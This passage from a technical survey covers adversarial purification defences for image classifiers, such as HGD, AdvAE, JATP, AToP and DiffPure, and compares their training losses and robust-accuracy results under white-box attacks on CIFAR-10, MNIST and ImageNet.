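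The NRP and CAFD ablations used transferred or oblivious attacks, so they cannot show which terms help against an attacker who also targets D. Zhou and colleagues ran such an attack on the complete systems, using DDN on the cleaning network and classifier together. Accuracy on attacked images was 2.2% with APE-GAN, 2.9% with HGD and 6.8% with CAFD. Naseer and colleagues report 63.0% for NRP on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, but their attack took only ten steps and used BPDA's approximate gradients.

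## Training against attacks on the whole pipeline

HGD came first in Google Brain's 2017 competition, but it gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD on the cleaning network and classifier together, using the code and trained weights released by Liao and colleagues. With an L∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with about 75% for the logit-trained HGD under oblivious attacks with the same budget. The attack also made the classifier choose a specific wrong class every time it was used for that purpose.

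The attack needed no new technique, because HGD is differentiable and has no random steps. Athalye and Carlini also argue that security against oblivious attacks is not useful in practice. A serious attacker would expect a defence and try to get around it. Carlini had helped define the oblivious threat model to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker.

### What stored attacks leave out

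An attack on F alone follows the gradient g(x) = ∇ₓ L(F(x), y). By the chain rule, an attack on the whole pipeline follows

∇ₓ L(F(D(x)), y) = J_D(x)ᵀ · g(D(x))

where J_D is the Jacobian of the cleaning network. Liao and colleagues computed all 210,000 of their training attacks on classifiers without a cleaning network. D therefore never trained on a perturbation shaped by its own Jacobian.

A variation on the linear model shows why this matters. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, where half the weights have a size of 0.15 and half 0.05. An oblivious attacker moves every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If D has learned this pattern of signs and subtracts however much of it an image contains, it removes the oblivious attack completely.

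An attacker who knows D can move the inputs with large weights along their signs and the inputs with small weights against them. Half of this perturbation matches the learned pattern and half opposes it, so the net amount of the pattern is zero and D subtracts nothing. The score shifts by

5,000 × 0.15 × 0.01 − 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

This is half the damage of the original attack on an undefended model, and more training on the first pattern would not reduce it.

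D could also learn to subtract the second pattern. But the weights in this example combine only these two patterns, so removing both would give every image the same score. Perturbations and image content affect the score through the same weights, so D cannot block one without blocking some of the other. Real networks are nonlinear and have more room for compromise, but the example suggests why defences against informed attackers tend to lower clean accuracy.

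### Min-max training with a fixed classifier

The usual remedy is to let the training attacks follow D as it changes:

1. Take a batch of clean images and their labels.
2. Run PGD on F(D(x)) with the current D, passing gradients back through both networks to the pixels.
3. Put the attacked images through D and F and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate the loss through F, but update only the weights of D.
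5. Repeat with the next batch, so that the new attacks target the updated D.

With a label loss, this procedure approximately solves

min over D of the average of max { L(F(D(x + δ)), y) : δ within the budget }

PGD only estimates the inner maximum, so the trained system may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. Ten-step PGD also needs ten forward and backward passes through both networks before each update, so an epoch takes about eleven times as much computation as an epoch of training on stored attacks.

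### AdvAE: a label loss and clean reconstruction

Li and colleagues call their version of this method AdvAE. They found that the min-max label loss alone could reduce clean accuracy, so they added a pixel loss on clean images:

L(F(D(x + δ)), y) + λ · R(D(x), x)

R is a reconstruction error, measured as the cross-entropy between pixel values. They set λ to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to 0 for MNIST, where the simpler loss already gave high clean accuracy. They trained against PGD, using 40 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

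Li and colleagues tested the complete systems on 1,000 images per attack. FGSM and PGD had full access to D and F, and PGD used the same settings as in training. The last row shows an adversarially trained classifier with no cleaning network.

| Defence | MNIST: clean, FGSM, PGD | CIFAR-10: clean, FGSM, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6%, 41.1%, 1.6% | 89.2%, 22.6%, 10.4% |
| HGD | 98.3%, 57.1%, 1.3% | 83.3%, 18.1%, 9.7% |
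| AdvAE | 99.1%, 96.9%, 94.8% | 63.5%, 50.8%, 43.6% |
| Adversarial training | 99.5%, 98.0%, 97.2% | 71.1%, 52.1%, 48.2% |

Under PGD, HGD was no better than no defence on either dataset, which agrees with the ImageNet result. AdvAE was far more robust. On MNIST it also beat Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Defense-GAN scored 44.0% under PGD with BPDA.

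On CIFAR-10, AdvAE lowered clean accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for HGD, even though AdvAE's loss function included a term meant to protect accuracy on clean images. Li and colleagues describe AdvAE's robustness as on a par with adversarial training, but its accuracy was 4.6 points lower than adversarial training's under PGD and 7.6 points lower on clean images.

The adversarially trained classifier was also a weak baseline. Another group's adversarially trained ResNet-18, described below with JATP, had 82.4% clean accuracy and 43.3% accuracy under 40-step PGD with the same budget. AdvAE had about the same accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 19 points lower. This comparison is rough because the classifiers and attack settings differ, but the gap is large.

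AdvAE behaved quite differently from HGD under oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-10, oblivious PGD lowered its accuracy only from 63.5% to 62.8%, so it already made nearly all of its errors on clean images. AdvAE was not robust to every informed attack, since a whole-pipeline Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to almost zero.

### A logit loss in place of labels

Min-max training does not require a label loss. Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022), in *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, trained a modified U-net with whole-pipeline PGD attacks and the loss

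Huber( Z(D(x′)), Z(x) )

This is HGD's logit loss with the Huber loss in place of the absolute difference. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Cann and colleagues chose it because some attacks push the logits extremely far, and a squared error would let those few examples dominate training. The attack maximised cross-entropy with the true label, so the method needs labelled images even though the loss for D does not use the labels.

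They found that this logit loss worked better than cross-entropy. They also tried adding several pixel losses, but these made no difference to performance, so they left them out. The first result extends the case for logit losses from oblivious attacks to attacks on the whole pipeline, although the comparison with cross-entropy appears only in a footnote that gives no figures.

Cann and colleagues wanted one cleaning network to protect many classifiers. They relied on a theory that divides a model's weaknesses into "features" and "bugs". Features are fragile patterns in the data that help to predict the class, so different classifiers tend to learn the same ones. Bugs are peculiar to one model. Training D with a single classifier gives it no way to separate the two, so it may learn to correct bugs that no other model has. They therefore also trained D with several fixed classifiers at once,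 computing each attack to raise their average loss. Such an attack should mostly exploit shared weaknesses. They report that the resulting networks protected ordinary classifiers not used in the training, including some trained on a different dataset, against attacks on the whole pipeline.

### JATP: when cleaning makes a robust classifier worse

The systems above start from an ordinary, fragile classifier. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that older cleaning networks made an already robust classifier much less robust. They call this the robustness degradation effect.

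They suggest two causes. One is that the training attacks are fixed and do not depend on D. To test this, they retrained the APE-GAN and HGD networks with their original losses, but on PGD attacks against the whole pipeline. Robustness improved considerably, so the choice of training images matters even when the loss stays the same. But robustness was still lower than that of the classifier alone.

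The other suggested cause is that D itself is easy to disturb. In one example, cleaned images were on average about 2.5 times as far from the originals as the attacked images were. An adversarially trained classifier is trained to withstand perturbations up to a certain size. An attacker who can make D enlarge a small perturbation can push the classifier's input well beyond that size without exceeding the attack budget.

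Their own method, JATP, computes its training attacks in feature space:

x* = the image within the budget that maximises d( f(D(x*)), f(D(x)) )

Here f gives the activations of an inner layer of the classifier, a ResNet-18. Like NRP's training attack, this attack maximises feature distance without using the true label, but it also passes through D, so it changes as D learns.

The loss for D has three parts:

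boosted cross-entropy + 5 · (1 − p_y(D(x))) · feature loss + 3 · pixel loss

In this formula, p_k is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k, and y is the true class. The boosted cross-entropy is

−log p_y(D(x*)) − log( 1 − max{ p_k(D(x*)) : k ≠ y } )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the label. The second penalises a high probability on any single wrong class. If the true class has a probability of 0.5 and one wrong class has 0.4, the two terms add up to 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20. If nine wrong classes share the other half equally, the sum is only 0.69 + 0.06 = 0.75, although the cross-entropy is the same in both cases.

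The feature loss is the mean squared difference between the activations for D(x*) and D(x), so its reference is the cleaned version of the clean image, not the original. Its weight is 5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class after the clean image has been cleaned. The weight is 0.5 when p is 0.9 and 4 when p is 0.2, so the term counts more for images that the system already classifies poorly. The pixel loss is the L2 distance between D(x*) and the original clean image x.

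Zhou and colleagues trained all the cleaning networks with a classifier made robust by TRADES. They then placed each network in front of three other ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained with a different form of adversarial training. In the table, "Standard" means the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and MMA and MART are later variants. Each cell gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the whole pipeline with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

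| Cleaning network | Standard | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4%, 43.3% | 82.9%, 43.6% | 78.2%, 48.5% |
| APE-GAN | 82.5%, 27.4% | 82.5%, 29.0% | 78.3%, 34.3% |
| HGD | 82.6%, 7.9% | 82.2%, 9.1% | 77.7%, 11.0% |
| NRP | 82.4%, 13.7% | 82.5%, 16.6% | 78.0%, 21.3% |
| JATP | 83.7%, 41.7% | 83.1%, 41.7% | 79.3%, 46.8% |

The problem does not show up in clean accuracy. The older networks changed clean accuracy by less than one point but lowered accuracy under PGD by 14 to 38 points, with HGD lowering it the most.

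JATP removed nearly all of this harm. Its network has the same architecture as the NRP network in the table, so their 28-point difference with the standard classifier comes from the training attack, the loss and other training settings. With the TRADES classifier used in training, JATP scored 43.3% under a whole-pipeline AutoAttack, while the three older networks scored between 16% and 19%.

But with all three new classifiers, accuracy under PGD was 1.6 to 1.8 points lower with JATP than with no cleaning network, and clean accuracy was 0.3 to 1.3 points higher. The results show how to avoid weakening a robust classifier, but they give little reason to put a cleaning network in front of one.

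Cann and colleagues raise a similar objection, that JATP needs a robust classifier to begin with, which defeats the purpose of adding a defence. They also found that a network trained by this method gave no robustness when reused with an ordinary classifier. They describe the method as training D and the classifier together, which fits a variant used by Zhou and colleagues, but the main version keeps the classifier fixed. The variant transferred slightly better between robust classifiers, but its accuracy under PGD was still within 0.8 points of the accuracy without a cleaning network.

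The JATP paper also has an ablation, published as a bar chart. Removing the boosted cross-entropy or the feature loss considerably reduced robustness. Removing the pixel loss mainly reduced the protection of classifiers that D had not trained with. This makes sense because all classifiers share the clean image as a reference, while the other two terms depend on one classifier's responses. It may also explain why Cann and colleagues reported that pixel losses made no difference. They may have judged performance mainly on the classifier used in training, and their method already used several classifiers to improve transfer.

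### AToP: fine-tuning a generative purifier

A purifier can start from a generative network that has already learned what natural images look like. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, fine-tuned such networks with a label loss while keeping the classifier fixed. Before an image reaches the purifier, a random transformation destroys part of it, and the purifier fills in what is missing. Their loss is

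the purifier's original loss + 0.1 · L(F(D(t(x′))), y)

where t is the random transformation and x′ is an attacked image. For their best purifier, the original loss combines a discriminator loss with an L1 pixel loss.

Unusually, that pixel loss compares the purifier's output with the attacked image x′ in the fine-tuning formula, not with the clean image x. It therefore trains the purifier to reproduce the perturbation along with the rest of the image, and only the label loss directly penalises the parts of the perturbation that change the classification. According to AToP's published explanation, the purifier may reconstruct perturbations as long as the classification remains correct.

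Fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 72.9% for a GAN-based purifier and from 44.7% to 59.2% for an autoencoder-based one. The attack used EOT and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the classifier was a WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, the gains were smaller, at 4.7 and 1.8 points.

Much of the robustness came from the random transformation. Lin and colleagues compared three versions with a ResNet-18, attacking each with 20 steps of PGD with EOT and an L2 budget of 1.0. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

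| Transformation | Without AToP | With AToP |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a quarter of the image | 93.4%, 15.0% | 93.4%, 22.5% |
| Add noise, then hide a quarter | 84.2%, 63.1% | 90.0%, 68.8% |
| Add noise, then regenerate every patch in turn | 76.0%, 26.2% | 80.0%, 41.6% |

Adding noise before hiding patches raised accuracy under attack by 48 points, and fine-tuning the noisy version raised it by another 5.7. The noise lowered clean accuracy by 9.2 points, but fine-tuning recovered 5.8 of them.

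AToP was trained against single-step FGSM, and the version without noise resisted that attack much better than iterated ones. With BPDA and an L∞ budget of 8/255, it scored 92.0% under FGSM but only 36.7% under 20-step PGD. A model trained with a label loss on FGSM images can also learn to exploit label leaking, so the high FGSM score is weak evidence of general robustness.

AutoAttack may also overstate AToP's robustness in its main results. For purifiers based on diffusion models, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT generally succeeded more often than AutoAttack, and the difference grew as the purifier added more noise. *ADBM* (2024) reached the same conclusion with exact gradients. AToP's purifiers are not diffusion models, but its best version also adds strong noise. A comparison in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from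 the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists AToP's accuracy under AutoAttack but not under PGD.

The cost of min-max training grows with the size of the purifier. Producing 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, avoid this cost by leaving the diffusion model unchanged and training a separate classifier to guide it. The guide minimises

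L(f(x), y) + 6 · max d( f(x), f(x′) )

where f gives the guide's logits and d measures the difference between its responses to the clean and the attacked image. This is a TRADES-style loss, and the training attacks pass only through the guide, not through the many steps of the diffusion model. During purification, the guide's gradients steer each step towards an image that fits a class and gives logits similar to those of the input. The defence is much cheaper to train than a fine-tuned diffusion model, but it has not trained on attacks against the complete pipeline.

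### AMRM-Pure: fine-tuning on stored attacks against the pipeline

*AMRM-Pure*, like MAEP, uses a network that predicts hidden patches of an image. Adversarial perturbations disturb the relationships between patches and make the predictions worse. The purifier therefore adjusts the input in small steps to reduce the prediction error, and the classifier receives the adjusted image. The basic version never trains on attacks. A robust version adds two stages of training:

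- Stage one adds random noise to the training images and computes attacks on the purifier and classifier together.
- Stage two fine-tunes the purifier on these attacked images with a label loss.

As published, the procedure finishes stage one before stage two begins. The attacks are therefore computed through the original purifier and are not updated as it changes. This puts the method between HGD, which trained on stored attacks against classifiers alone, and AdvAE, which computed new attacks at every step.

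The next table shows how fine-tuning affects the stronger of two versions, which uses a diffusion network called MaskDiT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a whole-pipeline attack with 200 steps of PGD, 20 EOT samples and exact gradients. The L∞ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0%, 50.6% | 93.1%, 62.1% |
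| CIFAR-100 | 70.0%, 24.4% | 69.9%, 29.9% |
| SVHN | 94.9%, 46.6% | 95.4%, 55.9% |
| ImageNet | 75.5%, 32.3% | 79.5%, 36.9% |

Robust accuracy rose on every dataset, and clean accuracy rose or stayed about the same. AdvAE, by contrast, lost a quarter of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. One plausible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning here starts from a purifier that already preserves image content well.

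However, the CIFAR-10 gain depends heavily on the number of time steps in the diffusion network. *AMRM-Pure* reports that fine-tuning changed robust accuracy by −0.1 points with 15 steps, +0.9 with 20, +11.6 with 25 and +6.5 with 30. The main results use 25 steps, the most favourable of the four settings. It is not clear why fine-tuning is so much more effective with 25 steps than with 20.

The same fine-tuned system's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy with a budget of 8/255 was 85.4% under BPDA, 75.8% under AutoAttack and 62.1% under PGD with EOT and exact gradients. The paper compares the AutoAttack figure with 63.4% for the best of three adversarially trained classifiers, which used a million extra training images. *ADBM* recommends AutoAttack for adversarially trained classifiers but PGD with EOT for purifiers, since these are the stronger tests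 of each. On that basis, the purifier scores 62.1% and the classifier 63.4%, so the purifier is no longer ahead. The purifier still has slightly higher clean accuracy (93.1% against 91.1%) and did not need the extra images.

### Cleaning or classifying?

D and F together form one network, so min-max training of D with a label loss is adversarial training of that network with its last layers frozen. The label loss does not require D's output to resemble its input. A large enough D could itself classify the image and output a stock pattern that F always assigns to the chosen class. Such a system might be robust even though D does not remove the perturbation from the image.

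One way to test whether D really cleans images is to move it to a classifier it has not trained with and compute new attacks on the new pipeline. If it does clean them, its protection should largely carry over. Li and colleagues ran this test for AdvAE on MNIST, training one version of D with a single convolutional classifier and another with three, including A and B below. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under whole-pipeline PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

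| New classifier | D trained with one classifier | D trained with three |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional A | 98.1%, 90.7% | 99.0%, 95.7% |
| Convolutional B | 96.8%, 88.2% | 99.1%, 93.8% |
| Convolutional C | 96.5%, 90.9% | 97.9%, 93.4% |
| Fully connected | 79.7%, 71.8% | 95.0%, 85.4% |

With the original classifier, the first version scored 99.1% on clean images and 94.8% under PGD. Most of its protection carried over to the other convolutional networks, so it had not just learned an encoding specific to one classifier. It did worse with the fully connected network, where even clean accuracy fell to 79.7%, so D must have changed clean digits in ways that suited convolutional networks but not this one.

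The AMRM-Pure results allow a similar check on CIFAR-10. The MaskDiT purifier, placed in front of a WideResNet-70-16, scored 52.1% under PGD with EOT before fine-tuning. It scored 58.4% after fine-tuning with a smaller WideResNet and 63.9% in another test, apparently after fine-tuning with the WideResNet-70-16 itself. These figures suggest that slightly more than half the gain from the label loss carried over to the new classifier, compared with about a third for the weaker version of the purifier. The rest of the gain was specific to the classifier used in fine-tuning, even though the two classifiers differ only in size.

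Lin and colleagues visually compared AToP's purified images before and after fine-tuning and observed that the purifier suppressed perturbations but also introduced "some additional information" that improved classification. Cann and colleagues, who do not describe their network as a denoiser, intend its output to be a representation that keeps robust features and discards fragile ones, even those present in the original image.

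A label loss thus seems to teach D some of both. The distinction matters little if D will only ever protect one classifier, but it weakens the case for a cleaning network. Min-max training of D needs attacks through two networks, so each step takes more computation than adversarial training of the classifier alone. The extra computation is worthwhile only if D can protect other models without retraining, and what D has learned about one particular classifier does not help with that.

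Training with several classifiers limits this kind of specialisation, because a pattern that only one of them recognises does little to reduce the total loss. In the AdvAE experiment, all three training classifiers were convolutional, but using them together still raised clean accuracy with the fully connected network from 79.7% to 95.0% and accuracy under PGD from 71.8% to 85.4%. Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10, where they expected transfer between larger models to be much harder.

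## Learning to remove random noise instead of attacks

Min-max training ties D to a training attack and a classifier. Other cleaning networks are trained without attacks, by learning to predict random Gaussian noise added to clean images. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoders were already trained with a little noise of one fixed strength, whereas diffusion models are trained on every noise level from almost none to pure static. Diffusion models were developed to generate images, so a defender can often use an existing one without further training.

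### The denoising loss

For a clean image x, a noise level t and a Gaussian noise pattern z, the training input is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z

The number aₜ is 1 at level 0 and falls towards 0 at the highest level, so the image fades as the noise grows. Training minimises the average, over images, levels and noise patterns, of

‖ z − ẑ(xₜ, t) ‖²

where ẑ is the network's prediction of the noise. Subtracting this prediction gives an estimate of the original image:

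x̂ = ( xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ẑ ) / √aₜ

The error of the estimate is tied directly to the error of the prediction:

‖x̂ − x‖² = ( (1 − aₜ) / aₜ ) · ‖z − ẑ‖²

The diffusion loss is therefore an L2 pixel loss with a weight that depends on the noise level. It differs from the loss of a network like DISCO mainly in the training input, which contains random noise instead of an attack.

Hoang and colleagues connect this loss to probability. Suppose y is an image plus noise of standard deviation σ. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of all the originals that could have produced y. A result known as Tweedie's formula gives this mean as

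y + σ² · ∇ log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images at y. The gradient points towards more probable images, so denoising moves an unusual image towards typical ones. As with MagNet, the defence relies on the same movement to correct attacked images, which training did not cover.

### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which places an existing diffusion model in front of a fixed classifier. It cleans an image in two stages:

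1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen level t*.
2. Run the diffusion model from t* back to 0 in many small steps, each of which removes some of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

Nie and colleagues set the noise level t*, which can run from 0 to 1, to 0.1 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and to 0.15 for ImageNet. At 0.1, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the usual scale for diffusion models, where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change a value by up to 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attack can make.

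This noise obscures fine detail, including the attacker's pattern, but does not cancel the attack. In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, an aligned perturbation of 0.01 per input shifts the score by 10. Random noise five times as large typically shifts it by √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, so nearly all of the attack's effect remains. The diffusion model has to rebuild the obscured detail from regularities it learned on clean images, and the defence works if the rebuilt detail no longer contains the attack.

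Nie and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after noise at level t, and qₜ the distribution of attacked images after the same noise. Then

∂/∂t KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It shrinks as the noise grows, unless the distributions are already identical. With enough noise, a network that restores clean images should therefore work almost as well on attacked ones.

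The theorem gives the direction of this change but not its speed. If an attack moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L2 distance between the clean and attacked versions is about 3.5 on the −1 to 1 scale. At t* = 0.1, the centres of the two noisy versions are still about 0.95 × 3.5 / 0.32 ≈ 10 standard deviations apart. The distributions over all images overlap more than this because images differ so much, but the calculation shows that noise at this level can leave a perturbation detectable.

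More noise also erases what the image shows. A second theorem by Nie and colleagues limits the distance between the cleaned image and the original. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with t*, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C₂ depends on the size of the network's outputs. Without noise, the right-hand side equals the size of the perturbation, and adding noise only raises it. The theorem therefore bounds the damage that cleaning can do, but does not prove that cleaning removes any of the perturbation. The bound is also loose, since for CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 the middle term alone is more than seven times the size of the largest 8/255 perturbation.

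In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the first theorem does not guarantee that the cleaned image belongs to the same class as the original. With too much noise, the reverse process can produce a natural-looking image of something else.

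### The promise of protection against any attack

Adversarial training often protects only against the kind of attack used in training. DiffPure's loss contains no attack, so in principle its protection isn't tied to a particular kind. Nie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. The L∞ and L2 columns show accuracy under AutoAttack. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

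| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure did better than each adversarially trained model, even against the attack that model was trained on. The attacks targeted DiffPure and the classifier together but used approximate gradients. Stronger attacks later lowered DiffPure's L∞ accuracy considerably.

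The loss also does not depend on the protected model, so one diffusion model can protect many classifiers and be trained without class labels. But like any pixel loss, it does not account for the classifier's decision boundary. The same weakness led to error amplification in the U-net that Liao and colleagues trained.

An attacker with a copy of the diffusion model can also try to steer the denoising itself. *DiffBreak* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that gradient-based attacks on these purifiers do this, mainly targeting the diffusion model and making its outputs follow an adversarial distribution instead of the distribution of natural images. Training does not protect against this, because the diffusion loss measures performance only on clean images with random noise. However, training on Gaussian noise instead of attacks allows some defences to offer mathematical guarantees.

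### ADBM: putting the attack back

*ADBM* argues that DiffPure is caught between two requirements. At a usable t*, noisy attacked images still differ noticeably from noisy clean ones, and the diffusion model has trained only on the clean ones. Raising t* reduces the difference but destroys the image. The method, whose full name is the adversarial diffusion bridge model, therefore adds a perturbation δ to the training input:

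xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z + cₜ · δ

cₜ = a_T · (1 − aₜ) / ( √aₜ · (1 − a_T) )

T is the noise level at which cleaning begins. The loss becomes

‖ z + ( cₜ / √(1 − aₜ) ) · δ − ẑ(xₜ, t) ‖²

At level T, cₜ equals √a_T, so the input is exactly what DiffPure would produce by adding noise to an attacked image. At level 0, cₜ is zero, so the perturbation is gone. The network learns to predict both the random noise and the remaining perturbation, which together separate xₜ from the faded clean image. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary diffusion loss, so a designer can fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning for ADBM took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

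To generate the perturbation, each training step passes the current estimate x̂ to the protected classifier and runs three steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to increase the classification loss. The noise pattern and level stay fixed during the PGD steps, which avoids averaging over many random draws. Training updates only the diffusion model's weights. The loss is still a pixel-type loss, so the training images are the only source of information about the decision boundary.

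The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16. For the two purifiers, the attack was PGD on the whole pipeline with 200 steps, 20 EOT samples and exact gradients. For the adversarially trained classifier, the attack was AutoAttack. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ attacks, with about 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
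| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM scored 5.5 points higher than DiffPure under the L∞ attack, the only kind it was trained on. It also scored 5.3 points higher under L1 and 2.5 under L2, so training on one attack did not harm protection against the others. The standard deviations were about two points, which makes the L2 gain uncertain. Adversarial training remained far ahead under L∞ attacks but far behind under L1 and L2. These results partly support the claim of broader protection, under a much stronger test than the original one.

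An ablation supports the idea that the plain loss lacks information about the classifier. Training on perturbations that maximised the diffusion model's own loss gave an average accuracy of 50.1% over the three attacks, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure and 53.5% for ADBM. Letting either the noise pattern or the noise level vary during the training attack reduced the average to 50.2%, so useful training attacks required both the classifier and fixed noise. Although the training attacks relied on one classifier, *ADBM* reports that the fine-tuned model protected a smaller WideResNet and a vision transformer about as well as versions trained for them. FlowPure also trains a generative purifier on attacked images.

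*ADBM* includes a theorem that the squared error after one denoising step is at most a constant times the training loss. A loss of zero would therefore mean perfect cleaning. But the loss cannot reach zero, because noise destroys information and the same noisy image could have come from several originals.

The extra training mattered less against attackers with less access. On SVHN, *ADBM* tests three attacks that only query the defended system and one that transfers perturbations from an undefended classifier, all with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy averaged 93.2% with ADBM, 92.2% with DiffPure and 81.4% with the best adversarially trained classifier.

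### How measured robustness fell

DiffPure's early figures already came from attacks on the whole pipeline, so the attacker's knowledge of the defence does not explain the later drops. The main obstacle to attacking DiffPure was the memory needed for exact gradients, since it runs its network about 100 times per image. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated through a shortened denoising process. The exact-gradient method in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* saves the intermediate images and recomputes each step when it needs the gradient.

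The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. All attacks used EOT. The fourth column gives the number of cleaned copies used for each classification.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient through DiffPure | Copies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | Identity function | 1 | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 1 | 70.6% |
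| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | Shortened process | 1 | 46.8% |
| MEFA | PGD, 100 steps | Exact | 1 | 43.5% |
| MEFA | PGD, 100 steps | Exact | 50 | 41.8% |

Most of the fall in DiffPure's accuracy came from better gradients. When Lee and Kim ran PGD, accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.9% with gradients from the shortened process. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with the better gradients only reduced accuracy to 63.6%. On a larger WideResNet, Lee and Kim report 51.1%, while *ADBM* reports 45.8% with exact gradients. Doubling the number of steps or EOT samples did not lower accuracy further, which suggests that PGD was close to its limit.

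On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the originally reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.9%. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% with 20-step PGD, and the MEFA attack reduced accuracy to 22% with 50 steps and 50 cleaned copies per image. The 22% comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about eight points, but the drop from both earlier figures is much larger.

Robustness to smaller perturbations held up much better. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 78.6% robust accuracy, Lee and Kim measured 79.5%, and the MEFA evaluation measured 77.7% with 50 copies or 70.0% with one. That budget is less than a third of the L2 distance that an 8/255 attack can reach. Noise at a usable level apparently protects against small perturbations, but much less against larger ones.

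DISCO's accuracy fell further under the same change in evaluation, from about 47% under BPDA to 0% when Lee and Kim attacked the whole pipeline with exact gradients. DiffPure's loss is no more related to the classifier's decision boundary than DISCO's, but the strong noise DiffPure adds made it harder to attack.

Better attacks also weakened the evidence that randomness makes a defence more robust. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version that used the same trained network. Robust accuracy was 70.6% with randomness and 39.9% without it, so randomness seemed to provide nearly half of the protection. In a similar comparison with exact gradients, *ADBM* reports 45.8% with randomness and 41.2% without it. Much of the apparent advantage must have arisen because a random process is hard to attack with poor gradients.

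GDMP is a diffusion purifier that guides its output towards the input image to preserve content. When the input contains an attack, this guidance also preserves the attack. Guidance by squared pixel error barely changed accuracy under BPDA (75.6%, against 75.2% without guidance), but lowered it from 38.4% to 24.1% under Lee and Kim's stronger PGD attack. Guidance by structural similarity gave the best clean accuracy, 93.8%, but only 6.9% robust accuracy.

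Adding a diffusion purifier to an already robust classifier did not help either. Lee and Kim started with an adversarially trained model that had 69.0% accuracy under PGD. Accuracy fell to 58.2% when they added a purifier that used 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps, and to 53.0% with 200 steps. Zhou and colleagues had seen similar drops with APE-GAN, HGD and NRP.

#### Repeated tries

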